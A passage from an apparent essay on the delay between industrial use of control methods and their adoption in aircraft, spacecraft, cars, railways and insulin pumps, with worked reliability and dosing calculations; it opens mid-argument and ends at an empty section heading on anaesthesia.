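This is about 80 times better than the autopilot's share requires, and it uses three channels that are each individually quite ordinary.

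The result depends on two assumptions. One is that all three channels are working when the last 36 seconds begin. If nobody has checked them since take-off two hours earlier, each has a 2 × 10⁻³ chance of having failed already. The chance that two have failed is then about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than the chance of a single freshly checked channel failing in the last 36 seconds. The channels therefore have to be compared throughout the approach, and a crew that loses one before the final stage has to follow the rules for a less capable system.

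The assumption of independence is harder to secure. The calculation multiplies two small numbers because it treats the failures as unrelated. If just one failure in a hundred comes from something the channels share, such as a power supply or a design mistake, it takes out all three together with a probability of

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per landing

That alone uses up the target for the whole system. Adding a fourth identical channel would do nothing about it.

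Regulators also limited how manufacturers can average risk. Suppose an automatic landing system causes an accident once in 100,000 uses, and an airline uses it for one landing in a hundred. Averaged over all landings, the accident rate is 10⁻⁷, which looks acceptable. The current rule from EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as landing by hand and forbids manufacturers from scaling failure probabilities by how rarely pilots use the system. Passengers landing in fog should therefore not face a higher risk because most landings happen in clear weather.

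Until 1970, American airworthiness rules for large aircraft covered only single failures of the control system. An amendment that April added provisions for combinations of failures and for automatic systems specifically.

By the end of the 1970s, many people in the industry wondered whether three channels were necessary. The requirement had originally made up for a lack of service history, but by then airlines had years of experience with low-visibility landings and engineers understood fog better. Interest was therefore growing in approving simpler fail-passive autopilots for some Category 3 landings, and the requirement had begun to loosen.

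### Digital flight control

In older aircraft, steel cables or rods run from the pilot's controls towards the control surfaces, usually assisted by hydraulic power on large aircraft. Fly-by-wire replaces the cables and rods with electrical signals. Sensors measure how the pilot moves the stick, and a computer uses this and readings of the aircraft's motion to calculate how far to move each surface.

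The main attraction of having a computer keep the aircraft steady was lower weight. An inherently stable aircraft needs a large tail, which adds weight and drag, but with computer control the tail can be smaller. Tomayko cites a Boeing study estimating that the KC-135 tanker's airframe could be 25% lighter with the same payload. But a very unstable aircraft needs corrections faster than a person can make them, so pilots can no longer switch off the computer and fly by hand, the option that had made autopilots acceptable.

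Early fly-by-wire aircraft used analogue electronics. Canada's Avro CF-105 interceptor flew in 1958 with two analogue channels, though the government cancelled the project a year later. Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976, also used analogue electrical signalling, with a mechanical backup. With digital computers, engineers could change the control rules by rewriting code, but they also had to work with software, which Tomayko calls a "troublesome, intractable medium".

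NASA's test aircraft was an F-8C fighter built in 1958. Its main control system was a single computer of the kind used in Apollo's lunar lander, with three channels of analogue electronics as backup. The engineers had removed the mechanical linkage, so there was no further backup. According to *An overview of NASA's digital fly-by-wire technology development program*, no aircraft had flown this way before.

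Gary Krier first flew the modified F-8 on 25 May 1972. He had already spent more than 200 hours in a simulator that reproduced the aircraft's hardware and software. He had also practised in an ordinary F-8 until he was convinced that he could land on one of the surrounding dry lakebeds using only engine power and the rudder. First flights at Edwards Air Force Base used the main runway in the opposite direction from normal, taking off towards thousands of feet of empty lakebed in case something went wrong. Only Krier bore the risk, and he knew about it and had an ejection seat.

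NASA reports that the analogue back-up was not needed on that flight or on any other in the programme. A second version had three digital channels and used the same model of IBM computer as the Space Shuttle, which had four-fold redundancy. The F-8 work exposed a hardware problem in those computers and helped with a dangerous oscillation in a Shuttle landing test, in which the pilot's corrections came too late and made the motion worse. The Shuttle therefore benefited at least somewhat from another vehicle's service history, although both vehicles were experimental.

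Air forces took up the technology quickly. The F-16 began with analogue computers. The F-18, which entered service in 1983, had digital ones but kept a mechanical connection to the tail. Tomayko writes that within ten years of Krier's flight, designers were using only digital control for new military aircraft.

The Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire to airline passengers in 1988. The aircraft kept two mechanical links, one from the pedals to the rudder and one from a trim wheel to the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. These let a crew hold the aircraft roughly level for a while as they tried to get the computers back, but they were not meant for a normal landing. To protect against a shared design mistake, Airbus used two types of flight-control computer with different processors and separately written software. This gives better protection than extra copies of the same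 computer would, though two teams working from the same specification can still make the same mistake.

Airbus removed the mechanical links gradually. The A340-600 of 2002 had an electrical back-up for the rudder instead of a linkage, and the A380 of 2007 had no mechanical back-up. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777 of 1995, kept cables to the stabiliser and two of the wing panels.

| Counting from | to the A320 (1988) | to the A380 (2007) |
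|---|---|---|
| Refinery computer at Port Arthur (1959) | 29 years | 48 years |
| Direct digital control at Texas City and Fleetwood (1962) | 26 years | 45 years |
| NASA's F-8 (1972) | 16 years | 35 years |

The first column gives the usual lag, and the second is closer to the time it took before an airliner's crew moved the control surfaces only through electronics. Neither column shows how much the refineries contributed. The F-8's computer came from the space programme and its methods came from missiles and aircraft, and it is hard to identify anything in it that engineers learned from making soda ash. Industry did provide a market that paid for computers to become smaller and more reliable.

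Sixteen years seemed short to the F-8's engineers, who knew the technology best. Tomayko found them "uniformly amazed" at how fast others took up their work. Pilots could still misunderstand what reliable computers were doing. Tomayko credits the A320's control system with a high level of success but observes that the aircraft's early crashes taught cockpit designers a great deal.

### The Kalman filter

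In 1960, Rudolf Kalman published the Kalman filter, a method for estimating something like a spacecraft's position from measurements that all contain errors. Eight years later it was used on a crewed flight around the Moon, without a period of use in factories first.

The filter alternates between predicting and correcting. Say a computer predicts from the laws of motion that a spacecraft is 100,000 km from Earth, with a typical error of 40 km. A sighting through a sextant then suggests 100,100 km, with a typical error of 30 km. The filter squares the errors to get the variances P = 1,600 and R = 900, and uses them to decide how far to move towards the measurement:

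K = P / (P + R) = 1,600 / 2,500 = 0.64

New estimate = 100,000 + 0.64 × 100 = 100,064 km

The new variance is (1 − K) × P = 576, so the typical error falls to 24 km, which is better than either source alone. The computer then predicts ahead to the next sighting, with uncertainty growing in the meantime, and repeats the correction. Apollo's version did this for position and velocity in three dimensions at once. It needed only the latest estimate and its uncertainty, not all past measurements, which suited a computer with very little memory.

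The first publicly known application of the Kalman filter was at NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s, according to *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985). *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation* (Smith, Schmidt and McGee, 1962) showed how a vehicle flying around the Moon could use the filter. Apollo 8 carried it around the Moon in December 1968.

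NASA had three substitutes for years of use. The first was simulation, which is unusually trustworthy for a spacecraft because gravity is so predictable. People and instruments are less predictable, and Hoag (1969), in *Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control Systems*, describes how NASA allowed for this. Jim Lovell, Apollo 8's navigator, had to measure angles between stars and the Earth's horizon, which looks blurred from space. On a simulator he consistently picked a line 32.8 km above sea level. Engineers loaded that number into the computer, but they had reason to doubt the simulator and planned to check the figure during the mission. Lovell's first eleven sightings in flight indicated 18.2 km, though later analysis put the figure nearer 23 km.

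The second substitute was independent tracking from the ground, which was the primary means of navigation. The onboard system only had to confirm that the trajectory was safe and get the crew home if they lost contact with Earth. On the way out, the filter made the following predictions of how closely Apollo 8 would pass the Moon.

| Stage | Predicted height above the Moon |
|---|---|
| Starting value from ground tracking | 129 km |
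| After 31 sightings of the Earth's horizon | 59 km below the surface |
| After recalibrating the sextant and 9 more sightings | 172 km |
| After 16 sightings of the Moon's horizon | 124 km |
| After the last 15 sightings | 125 km |
| Later reconstruction from ground tracking | 127 km |

For part of the journey, the filter predicted a crash. This did not surprise Hoag, because the spacecraft was far from both bodies and the sightings gave little information about where it would end up. The sextant also had a constant error of one 10-arcsecond step, and a filter that averages out random errors does not remove a constant one unless it is designed to correct for it. By the end of the journey, the filter's estimate was accurate to within about 2 km. The crew also had a better estimate from the ground, without which they would have found it hard to decide whether to believe the onboard one.

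The third substitute was the crew. After each sighting, the computer displayed how much it would change its estimate of position and velocity, and the navigator chose whether to accept the change. The computer's role was low-stakes, like the autopilot's in cruise, because the navigator could reject a bad result.

Other phases left less room for refusal. On Apollo 9, in March 1969, two astronauts flew the lunar module away from the command module in Earth orbit and had to find their way back, because the lunar module could not survive re-entry. The lunar module computed the critical manoeuvre from its radar, the command module from optical sightings, and mission control from ground tracking. The three results agreed to within 0.1 metres per second on the forward part of the manoeuvre, a change of about 6 metres per second, and their start times were within 24 seconds of each other. The planners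 had also chosen a flight path simple enough for the astronauts to calculate from charts if the primary system failed. The contractor TRW simulated rendezvous on several missions with different mixtures of onboard and ground estimates, including a ground update for cases where the onboard filter was not good enough.

By March 1969 the Apollo guidance systems had operated in space for only 420 hours over eight flights, four of them uncrewed. They had one equipment failure, a pin that fell out of a back-up counter and left it sticky until the navigator freed it with a hand tool. This is encouraging, but 420 hours was too short to establish even the reliability that Monsanto and DuPont wanted from a plant computer.

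Apollo 8 also did not quite prove that a crew could get home using the filter alone, and no Apollo crew ever had to try. Lovell made 138 sightings on the return, and engineers later calculated how the return would have gone if the crew had relied on them without help from the ground. The angle of entry into the atmosphere would have been well within limits, but the estimated rate of descent was off by 236 feet per second, more than the conservative tolerance of 200. Hoag still judged the ability to return safely "clearly demonstrated", because a crew without ground contact would have kept taking sightings in the last 16 hours, and a simulation showed that those sightings would have reduced the error.

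## How long did it take in cars and trains?

Airliners had anti-lock brakes in 1952, but cars did not get them in their modern digital form until 1978, when electronics had become cheap and tough enough for a car. The technology started in a safety-critical role, unlike PLCs, which were used in factories before they were used for emergency shutdown.

The lag for cars also has a different endpoint. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so no official examines a new brake controller before sale as the FAA would examine an autopilot. European authorities do approve each type of car. Because of these differences, the dates below are mostly those of first sale, along with the date of any legal requirement.

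### Anti-lock brakes

A braking tyre always slips a little. Engineers measure this as

slip = (v − w) / v

where v is the car's speed and w is the speed of the tread as it goes round the wheel. If the car is doing 100 km/h and the tread 85 km/h, slip is 15%. On most hard surfaces grip is strongest at roughly that level. If the driver brakes harder, the wheel soon stops turning, slip reaches 100% and the tyre slides. A car with locked front wheels goes straight on however the driver steers, and one with locked rear wheels can spin.

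An anti-lock system detects that a wheel is about to lock, releases the pressure on its brake, lets the wheel speed up and reapplies the pressure, many times a second. It can detect locking without measuring the car's speed, because tyres can slow a car by only about 10 metres per second every second. A wheel that drops from 20 metres per second to zero in a fifth of a second is slowing ten times as fast as that, so it must be locking.

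Dunlop's Maxaret kept aircraft wheels from locking under braking, and it did so without electronics. Motor Sport's *The Dunlop Maxaret* (January 1959, republished 2014) describes a small flywheel geared to the aircraft's wheel. When the wheel slowed too sharply, the flywheel ran on ahead of its shaft and opened a valve that released the brake pressure. Pilots needed the device because they sat up to 30 feet from the wheels and could not feel them lock. A locked wheel on a Viscount airliner could burn through its tyre in less than three seconds. By 1959 the Maxaret was almost universal on aircraft.

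Dunlop also tried the Maxaret, its anti-lock braking system, on a Jaguar. On a wet, greasy aerodrome, the magazine's writer could brake hard while steering through an S-bend. Dunlop's test driver spun when he tried this with the system switched off. But the system was too expensive, and it needed a pump to keep the brake fluid under pressure, which only one production car, the Citroën DS, then had. According to PistonHeads, the Jensen FF of 1966 was the first production car with a Maxaret. Chrysler followed in late 1970 with an electronic system that monitored individual wheels.

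The mechanical sensors that worked on aircraft were not good enough for most cars. Zwischengas' *Vor 50 Jahren Bosch Anti Blockier System serienreif*, which reads like a Mercedes press release, explains that a car's sensors had to cope with bends, bumps, dirt and heat. In 1967 Daimler-Benz and Teldix settled on sensors that measure wheel speed magnetically, without touching the wheel. They showed a working anti-lock system in 1970, but its analogue electronics were too fragile to sell. Integrated circuits solved that problem, and in December 1978 Mercedes began offering a digital version, developed with Bosch, for an extra 2,217.60 marks. According to Johnson's *Hitting the Brakes*, a history of the technology, engineers also had to form a community around understanding skidding before they could build instruments to prevent it.

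### The American truck rule

Meanwhile, the US government had tried to get anti-lock brakes onto heavy trucks by law. From March 1975, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required trucks with air brakes to stop in much shorter distances without locking their wheels for more than a moment. NHTSA maintained that manufacturers could meet the standard however they liked, but in practice they needed anti-lock systems.

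Many of the anti-lock devices malfunctioned, according to the appeal court's judgment in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Ely, 1978). The haulier Consolidated Freightways found 65% of the devices on its trailers malfunctioning in one spot check and 48% in another, and General Motors found 59% not working in its own check. These checks covered few vehicles, and the companies reporting them had reasons to dislike the rule. Still, radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning, and the bus company Greyhound disconnected the devices when its new buses arrived.

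NHTSA had relied on the anti-lock systems' service history. In 1974 it cited "millions of axle miles" with a malfunction rate similar to that of other truck equipment and no accidents attributable to the systems. The serious trouble began with mass production, when manufacturers combined the systems with redesigned axles and brakes. One manufacturer told NHTSA that the standard required 40,000 new part numbers. An anti-lock failure was also worse on the new trucks than on old ones, because the new front brakes were strong enough to lock the wheels violently.

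In April 1978, eight months before Mercedes began selling its system, the court struck down the required stopping distances from 60 miles per hour and with them the need for anti-lock brakes. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Levin, 1978), written on NHTSA's behalf, explains that most of the standard survived. NHTSA did not require anti-lock brakes on heavy vehicles again until March 1995, when it also reinstated stopping distances in *Stopping Distance Requirements for Vehicles Equipped With Air Brake Systems* (1995).

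| Event | Year | Years after first aircraft use |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes on aircraft | 1952 | 0 |
| Knorr's version for trains | 1954 | 2 |
| Jensen FF | 1966 | 14 |
| Chrysler Imperial | 1970 | 18 |
| First US truck rule takes effect | 1975 | 23 |
| Digital system in the Mercedes S-Class | 1978 | 26 |
| Second US rule for heavy vehicles | 1995 | 43 |

### What anti-lock brakes did to crashes

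By the 1990s anti-lock brakes worked very well on the test track. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) reports NHTSA tests in which expert drivers made 494 emergency stops with four-wheel systems switched on. The vehicle stayed straight every time. With the systems off, it turned at least slightly in about half of the stops. The main drawback was that anti-lock brakes lengthened stops on gravel by 28%, because a locked wheel piles up stones in front of itself, which helps slow the vehicle.

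Crashes on real roads were another matter. An early NHTSA study compared the last two model years of various cars without anti-lock brakes and the first two with them. It counted fatal crashes in which a car left the road, and divided them by fatal collisions between vehicles on dry roads, which the brakes should hardly affect:

Without: 431 / 1,021 = 0.42

With: 463 / 858 = 0.54

This is a 28% increase in the type of crash that better control should have prevented. Some drivers may have lifted their foot when the pedal began to vibrate, or pumped it as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes. The safety community ran campaigns telling drivers to keep pressing, and in data from 1995 to 2007 the increase was down to 9%. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, and with other vehicles on wet roads, fell enough to bring the net effect on fatal crashes close to zero. Crashes of all severities fell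 by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks.

Kahane and Dang could not explain the remaining increase. It seems clear, though, that decades of use on aircraft had tested the mechanism with trained pilots on runways but had revealed little about how millions of ordinary drivers would behave with it. In 1996, NHTSA indefinitely postponed a decision on whether to require the brakes on cars.

### Electronic stability control

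Electronic stability control uses the same wheel sensors and brake valves to help keep the car turning as the driver intends. A computer works out how quickly the car should be turning from the steering angle and speed, and compares this with how quickly it is actually turning. If the tail slides outwards in a left-hand bend, the computer brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the nose back to the right. It can also cut engine power.

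Mercedes introduced electronic stability control in 1995. Anton van Zanten, who developed it at Bosch, recalls in Mercedes-Benz's *40 years of assistance systems* that the work took about ten years and that "at first none of the car manufacturers wanted it". Digital anti-lock brakes had been on the market for 17 years by then, so much of the hardware had already been used on the road.

Stability control became a legal requirement fairly quickly. NHTSA issued *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* in 2007 and phased the rule in, covering all new light vehicles from September 2011, 16 years after stability control first went on sale. Every stability control system includes anti-lock brakes, so the rule also put those on every new car, although no American rule had ever explicitly required them on cars.

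This time the effect on deaths was large. Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, compared the same models just before and just after they received the system. Among cars without it, there were 353 fatal rollovers for every 1,437 fatal crashes of a kind it could hardly influence. Among cars with it, there were 98 for every 986:

1 − (98 / 986) / (353 / 1,437) = 0.60

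So fatal rollovers fell by about 60%. The results for other crashes were smaller but still impressive.

| Type of fatal crash | Change in cars | Change in light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Rollover as the first event | −60% | −74% |
| All single-vehicle crashes, excluding those with pedestrians and cyclists | −38% | −56% |
| Collisions between vehicles, driver at fault | −16% | −16% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | no significant change | no significant change |

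Early estimates of the effect of electronic stability control (ESC) were based mostly on luxury cars, but Kahane's included many ordinary ones. *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) used crashes of all severities and a different method, and found a 48% lower risk of rollover. NHTSA estimated that ESC saved more than 7,000 lives from 2011 to 2015.

One likely reason for the difference from anti-lock brakes is that stability control often intervenes without the driver noticing, so drivers have no new pedal technique to learn or get wrong.

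### Model predictive control

Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead within limits, was first used in a refinery in 1973, at Shell. Ford began exploring it for cars in the early 1990s. Nearly 20 years later, *The Development of Model Predictive Control in Automotive Industry*, by Hrovat, Di Cairano and colleagues, described several fully drivable prototypes but no production car that used the method.

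Their idle-speed controller shows why it took so long. An idling engine should turn as slowly as possible to save fuel, but it may stall when the air conditioning or power steering suddenly draws power. The controller adjusted the air supply and spark timing every 30 milliseconds, 2,000 times as often as a refinery controller that runs once a minute. *Automotive Applications of Model Predictive Control* (Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2019) says the first studies, in the mid-1990s, were usually only simulations because the computers in cars were too slow.

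Researchers reduced the computing needed in the car by doing the planning in advance. For some problems, they could divide all possible conditions of the engine into regions and calculate a simple formula for each. The car's computer then only has to find the right region and apply its formula. Ford's prototype used this method and cut fuel consumption at idle by about 4.5% in drive and 6.5% in neutral. But the number of regions can grow very quickly as the problem gets larger, and a carmaker will rarely pay for a better processor to suit one controller. Another obstacle, according to Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, is that the engineers who tune controllers in cars often haven't learned the method.

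In 2018 General Motors and the software firm ODYS reported a controller for mass production. Bemporad, Bernardini and colleagues (2018), in *Model Predictive Control of Turbocharged Gasoline Engines for Mass Production*, describe how it coordinates the throttle, the turbocharger's bypass valve and the timing of the engine's valves to deliver the torque the driver wants. Each of its controllers includes a Kalman filter to estimate what the sensors do not measure directly. General Motors scheduled the engines for production from that year, which gives a lag of

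2018 − 1973 = 45 years

This is longer than any lag for the PLC, and it ends in a role that isn't fully safety-critical. Engine torque matters less for safety than braking or steering, because a driver can usually brake against an engine that pulls too hard and coast if it stops pulling, although a sudden surge near a pedestrian could still kill. For steering, the lag may not have ended. Model predictive control is now a standard tool for steering experimental automated vehicles along a planned path, but *AutoMPC* (Schildbach and Pflughaupt, 2025) still lists heavy computation and difficult implementation as obstacles to using it in production vehicles. A carmaker could be using it without saying so publicly, but if none is, the lag for steering has passed 50 years.

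It took 45 years mainly because simpler controllers ran engines well enough and because, until the 2000s, the computers in cars could not do the calculation fast enough. Caution about safety was a minor reason.

### Steering without a mechanical link

In ordinary power steering, a motor or pump helps the driver, but a steel shaft still connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. Steer-by-wire replaces the shaft with sensors, a computer and motors. The Infiniti Q50 of 2013 was the first production car to use it for normal driving. The Q50 kept the shaft as a backup, with a clutch that reconnected the shaft if the electronics failed. Tesla's Cybertruck, first delivered in November 2023, has no such shaft.

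Airliners had taken both steps long before. The Q50 came 25 years after the A320, and the Cybertruck 16 years after the A380, the first Airbus without a mechanical backup. Regulation did not hold carmakers back for most of that time, at least in Europe, where UN Regulation 79 has allowed steering without a mechanical link since the mid-2000s. Chinese regulators approved such a system in NIO's ET9, and deliveries began in 2025.

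A fault in electronic steering is harder to make safe than a fault in a car's other electronic systems. When anti-lock brakes or stability control detect a fault, they can switch themselves off and leave the driver with ordinary brakes. If steer-by-wire without a shaft switches itself off, the driver has no steering. A car travelling at 100 km/h and heading 2 degrees off the lane's direction drifts sideways by about a metre every second, which is often enough to cross the line before the driver can brake much. The system therefore has to be fail-operational, like the Trident's autopilot in fog, at a price car buyers will pay.

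### Fuzzy control on the Sendai subway

Fuzzy control took only 13 years to get from a laboratory to a passenger railway. It uses rules like "if the train is slightly too fast, brake gently", and treats "slightly too fast" as a matter of degree instead of simply true or false. Suppose a train approaching a platform is 3 km/h above its target speed. The controller might rate "slightly too fast" as 0.7 true and "much too fast" as 0.3 true. If the rule for the first asks for 20% braking and the rule for the second asks for 60%, a simple version of the method takes the weighted average:

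0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%

As the speed changes, the braking changes smoothly too, which is pleasant for standing passengers.

Ebrahim Mamdani and Seto Assilian first used fuzzy logic to control a small steam engine at Queen Mary College in London, and Mamdani published the work in 1974. The Danish company F.L. Smidth then applied the idea to cement kilns and was selling it by about 1980. Kilns suited it because they are slow and hard to describe with equations, but experienced operators can explain what they do. In July 1987 the Japanese city of Sendai opened a subway line on which a fuzzy controller from Hitachi accelerated the trains, braked them and stopped them at the platforms.

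The lag is only about seven years counting from the kilns, but the fuzzy controller did not have to keep the trains apart. A separate system enforced the speed limits and could apply the brakes, and a driver sat at the front. If the fuzzy rules had given bad commands, the likely results were a jerky ride or a missed stopping mark. Sendai shows how quickly a new method can enter a safety-critical vehicle when older safeguards limit the effects of its mistakes.

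### Computer-based signalling and the option of stopping

Signalling has no such guard above it. For most of the twentieth century, the interlockings that keep trains out of each other's way used levers or relays. When a railway relay loses current, gravity pulls its contacts open and the signal turns red, which is the safe state. A computer has no natural safe state, since a faulty output can stick at "go" as easily as at "stop".

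Sweden put an early computer-based interlocking, made by Ericsson, into service at Gothenburg in 1978. It ran two separately written programs and compared their results. British Rail followed in 1985 with its Solid State Interlocking at Leamington Spa, in which three processors vote and two can shut down the third if its result differs from theirs. If the system can no longer confirm that its results are reliable, it turns the signals red. The Gothenburg system came 19 years after the refinery computer of 1959 and the Leamington Spa system 26 years after it, compared with 29 years for the A320.

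Railways could accept computers somewhat earlier partly because a train can stop. Its brakes have long worked on the same principle as the relays, so that a loss of air pressure applies them. A controller that detects its own failure can therefore make the train safe by giving up. This changes what engineers have to prove. Say a signalling computer fails once in 20,000 hours, and its checks catch 999 of every 1,000 failures in time to turn the signals red. The rate of dangerous failures is then

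1/20,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

which is within SIL 3, even though the computer itself is quite unreliable. The other failures only make people late. On a fly-by-wire airliner, something else would still have to keep flying the aircraft. Engineers can also test the checks deliberately, by feeding in faults, much faster than they could observe enough rare failures in service.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A train that halts in a burning tunnel is in more danger than one that keeps going, and when signals fail at red, staff have to authorise trains to pass them, which reintroduces the risk of human error. The calculation also covers only failures that the checks can recognise. Even the old relays could not protect against every installation mistake. At Clapham Junction in London in December 1988, a loose wire fed current to a relay that should have had none, so the signal did not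 turn red, and 35 people died.

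## How long did it take in medicine?

Medicine has the longest lag so far. Factories had PID controllers with three adjustable terms in 1939, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve an insulin pump that used PID to adjust doses automatically until 2016, 77 years later. For nearly half of that time, the main obstacle was the lack of an accurate wearable glucose sensor. Doctors tried automatic anaesthesia on patients in 1950, but American regulators have still approved very little of it.

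### Why insulin is hard to control

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. If they take too little, their blood glucose rises. This can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid, within a day or so, and it damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. If they take too much, their glucose falls, and a severe low can cause unconsciousness or death.

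In an automatic system, a sensor measures glucose in the fluid just under the skin every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers the insulin through a thin tube. This is the same loop as the water tank's, except that the tank's controller can switch off the heater and let the incoming water cool the tank, while the pump can stop adding insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered.

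Insulin is also slow. Templer (2022), in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, gives 10 to 15 minutes before it starts to act, 40 to 60 minutes to its full effect and up to 4 to 6 hours until it wears off. Suppose someone's glucose is 12 mmol/l, the target is 6, and each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 2. The right dose is 3 units. An hour later a third of the insulin has acted, and glucose is down to 10. A controller that considered only this reading would give 2 more units. The 5 units would together lower glucose by 10, to 2 mmol/l, which is low enough to make the person pass out. The controller therefore has to subtract the 2 units that have not acted yet:

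(10 − 6) / 2 − 2 = 0 units

A well-tuned controller won't stay well tuned, because the patient's insulin needs change. *Coming of age* (Thabit and Hovorka, 2016) reports that the insulin a person needs can vary from a third to three times the planned amount, even without illness. Glucose also takes 5 to 15 minutes to pass from the blood into the fluid that the sensor measures, so the controller always works with slightly old information.

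### Waiting for a sensor

Arnold Kadish built the first closed loop for insulin in the early 1960s and published a successful trial on one volunteer in 1963. It was an on-off controller like the oven thermostat, but it worked in both directions. One pump injected insulin when blood glucose rose above an upper limit, and another injected glucose or glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose, when the level fell below a lower limit.

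In 1974 a Canadian group and a German group each described a computer-controlled version. Miles Laboratories began selling the German one as the Biostator in 1977. It continuously drew blood from one arm and infused insulin into the other, or sugar solution to counteract an insulin overdose. But it was the size of a refrigerator, according to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, so patients couldn't use it in daily life. Hospitals used it mainly for research, and sometimes to work out a patient's doses during a stay of 24 to 36 hours.

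Size soon stopped being the main obstacle. In the early 1980s a Japanese group led by Motoaki Shichiri built a 400-gram system that fitted in a jacket pocket. Its sensor already sat under the skin, but making such sensors accurate enough for everyday use took decades more. Thabit and Hovorka put the average error of earlier commercial sensors at 15–20% and that of the generation on sale in 2016 at 9–11%, which they consider compatible with safe automatic dosing. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* cites simulations that also indicate an error of 10% or less is good enough.

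If a person's true glucose is 3.5 mmol/l, below the usual safe limit of 3.9, a sensor reading 20% too high shows 4.2, and the pump keeps delivering insulin. With an error of only 10%, the sensor shows 3.85 and the pump stops.

By the early 1980s, engineers had small pumps, small computers and a control method more than 40 years old. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes that insulin pumps had been available for over 20 years when sensors became reliable enough. This suggests that engineers spent roughly 35 of the 77 years waiting for the sensor. The wait was arguably longer, because PID control cannot work without a measurement and nobody had automated blood-glucose control before Kadish.

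| Counting from | Years to the first approved pump of this kind (2016) |
|---|---|
| PID controllers with three adjustable terms (1939) | 77 |
| Kadish's published trial (1963) | 53 |
| The Biostator goes on sale (1977) | 39 |
| First trial in which a hybrid system clearly improved overnight control (2008) | 8 |

The algorithm also gained authority step by step over the last few years. In 2009 the American manufacturer Medtronic began selling a pump that could stop insulin by itself for up to two hours when glucose fell too low. In 2015 it added a pump that stopped insulin when it predicted that glucose would fall too low. Neither could automatically give extra insulin. This order was sensible because missing insulin for two hours usually does much less harm than an overdose.

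### The first approved pump

The FDA received Medtronic's application for the MiniMed 670G on 16 June 2016 and approved it on 28 September, only 104 days later. The 670G is a "hybrid" system, which adjusts the background flow of insulin but leaves the user to enter the carbohydrates in each meal and request a dose. The FDA limited it to people aged 14 and over. It also required users to check their blood with a finger prick before choosing a dose, rather than rely on the sensor's readings, even though the pump itself adjusted their insulin from those same readings all day (FDA, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, 2016).

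The main trial followed 94 adults and 30 adolescents for three months at home. *New closed-loop insulin systems* points out that the trial had no control group and compared participants only with their own earlier results. The share of time their glucose was between 3.9 and 10 mmol/l rose from 69% to 74% in adults and from 60% to 67% in adolescents. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. medwireNews' *Hyperglycaemia most frequent issue with artificial pancreas use* (2016) reports 28 device-related adverse events, all mild and most involving high glucose. Four serious adverse events were unrelated to the device.

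The trial covered 12,389 patient-days, as *Pivotal trial of a hybrid closed-loop system in type 1 diabetes (T1D)* (2016) reports. With no severe lows in that time, one can be 95% confident that the true rate was below

3 / 12,389 = 1 per 4,130 patient-days

or about one per person every 11 years. Samad and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than 200,000 people had the system. If the true rate had been at that limit, they would have had about 18,000 severe lows a year between them. People who dose by hand have severe lows too, so this is not an argument against the pump. It does mean that the trial was far too small to establish safety by counting alone. The FDA was also relying on limits on how much insulin the algorithm could give, and on a user who could check the reading and eat some sugar.

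Participants in the trial had used the automatic mode for a median of 87% of the time, but Templer cites a study in which 33% of users had stopped using it within a year because of trouble with sensors, difficulty getting supplies or fear of low blood sugar. Later systems seem to have largely solved this problem. *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024) reports that the automatic mode is in use 90–99% of the time for most of them in everyday life.

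Some patients and their families did not wait for approval. From 2013, under the slogan "#WeAreNotWaiting", they shared free software online that linked ordinary pumps and sensors into a closed loop. Templer cites an estimate of more than 2,000 users. Users reported good results, but each could change the algorithm, so their experience is hard to combine into one service history. The FDA later cleared a version of one of these programs, Tidepool Loop.

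### PID or prediction?

PID is not a natural fit for a drug that takes an hour to reach its full effect. The 670G's designers added an estimate of the insulin still acting, a signal for announced meals, and adaptation that updates the controller's settings for each patient. Adaptive control, which had little success in refineries, became part of a product that people wear while they sleep.

Model predictive control handles the delay more directly, because it predicts the effect of insulin already given before choosing the next dose. The FDA approved Control-IQ, which the American firm Tandem built on this method, in December 2019. Counting from Shell's refinery in 1973, the lag is 46 years, a year longer than for General Motors' engines. This time the method had to wait for the same sensors as PID, not for faster computers, since these pumps adjust insulin only every 5 to 10 minutes.

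By 2024 most of the commercial systems that Kadiyala and colleagues list used model predictive control, while Medtronic kept PID. Both types showed broadly similar gains in trials against less automated treatment. No randomised trial had compared different makers' systems directly, so it remains unclear whether prediction makes much difference once a PID controller also accounts for insulin still active in the body.

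Even in larger trials, small numbers of adverse events are hard to interpret. In a 13-week trial of the iLet, another predictive system, the device group had 10 severe lows and the comparison group had 3. The device group was about twice as large, which accounts for much of the gap, and the rest could easily be chance. Pooled results from trials of various systems show no increase in severe lows or ketoacidosis, and about 10 percentage points more time in the target range.

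None of these systems is fully automatic, since the user still has to announce meals. Templer found only one fully closed-loop device on the market, along with its predecessor. It is a bedside machine that works through the veins, much like the Biostator, and Japan allows its use only around the time of surgery, for at most three days.

### Anaesthesia steered by brain waves

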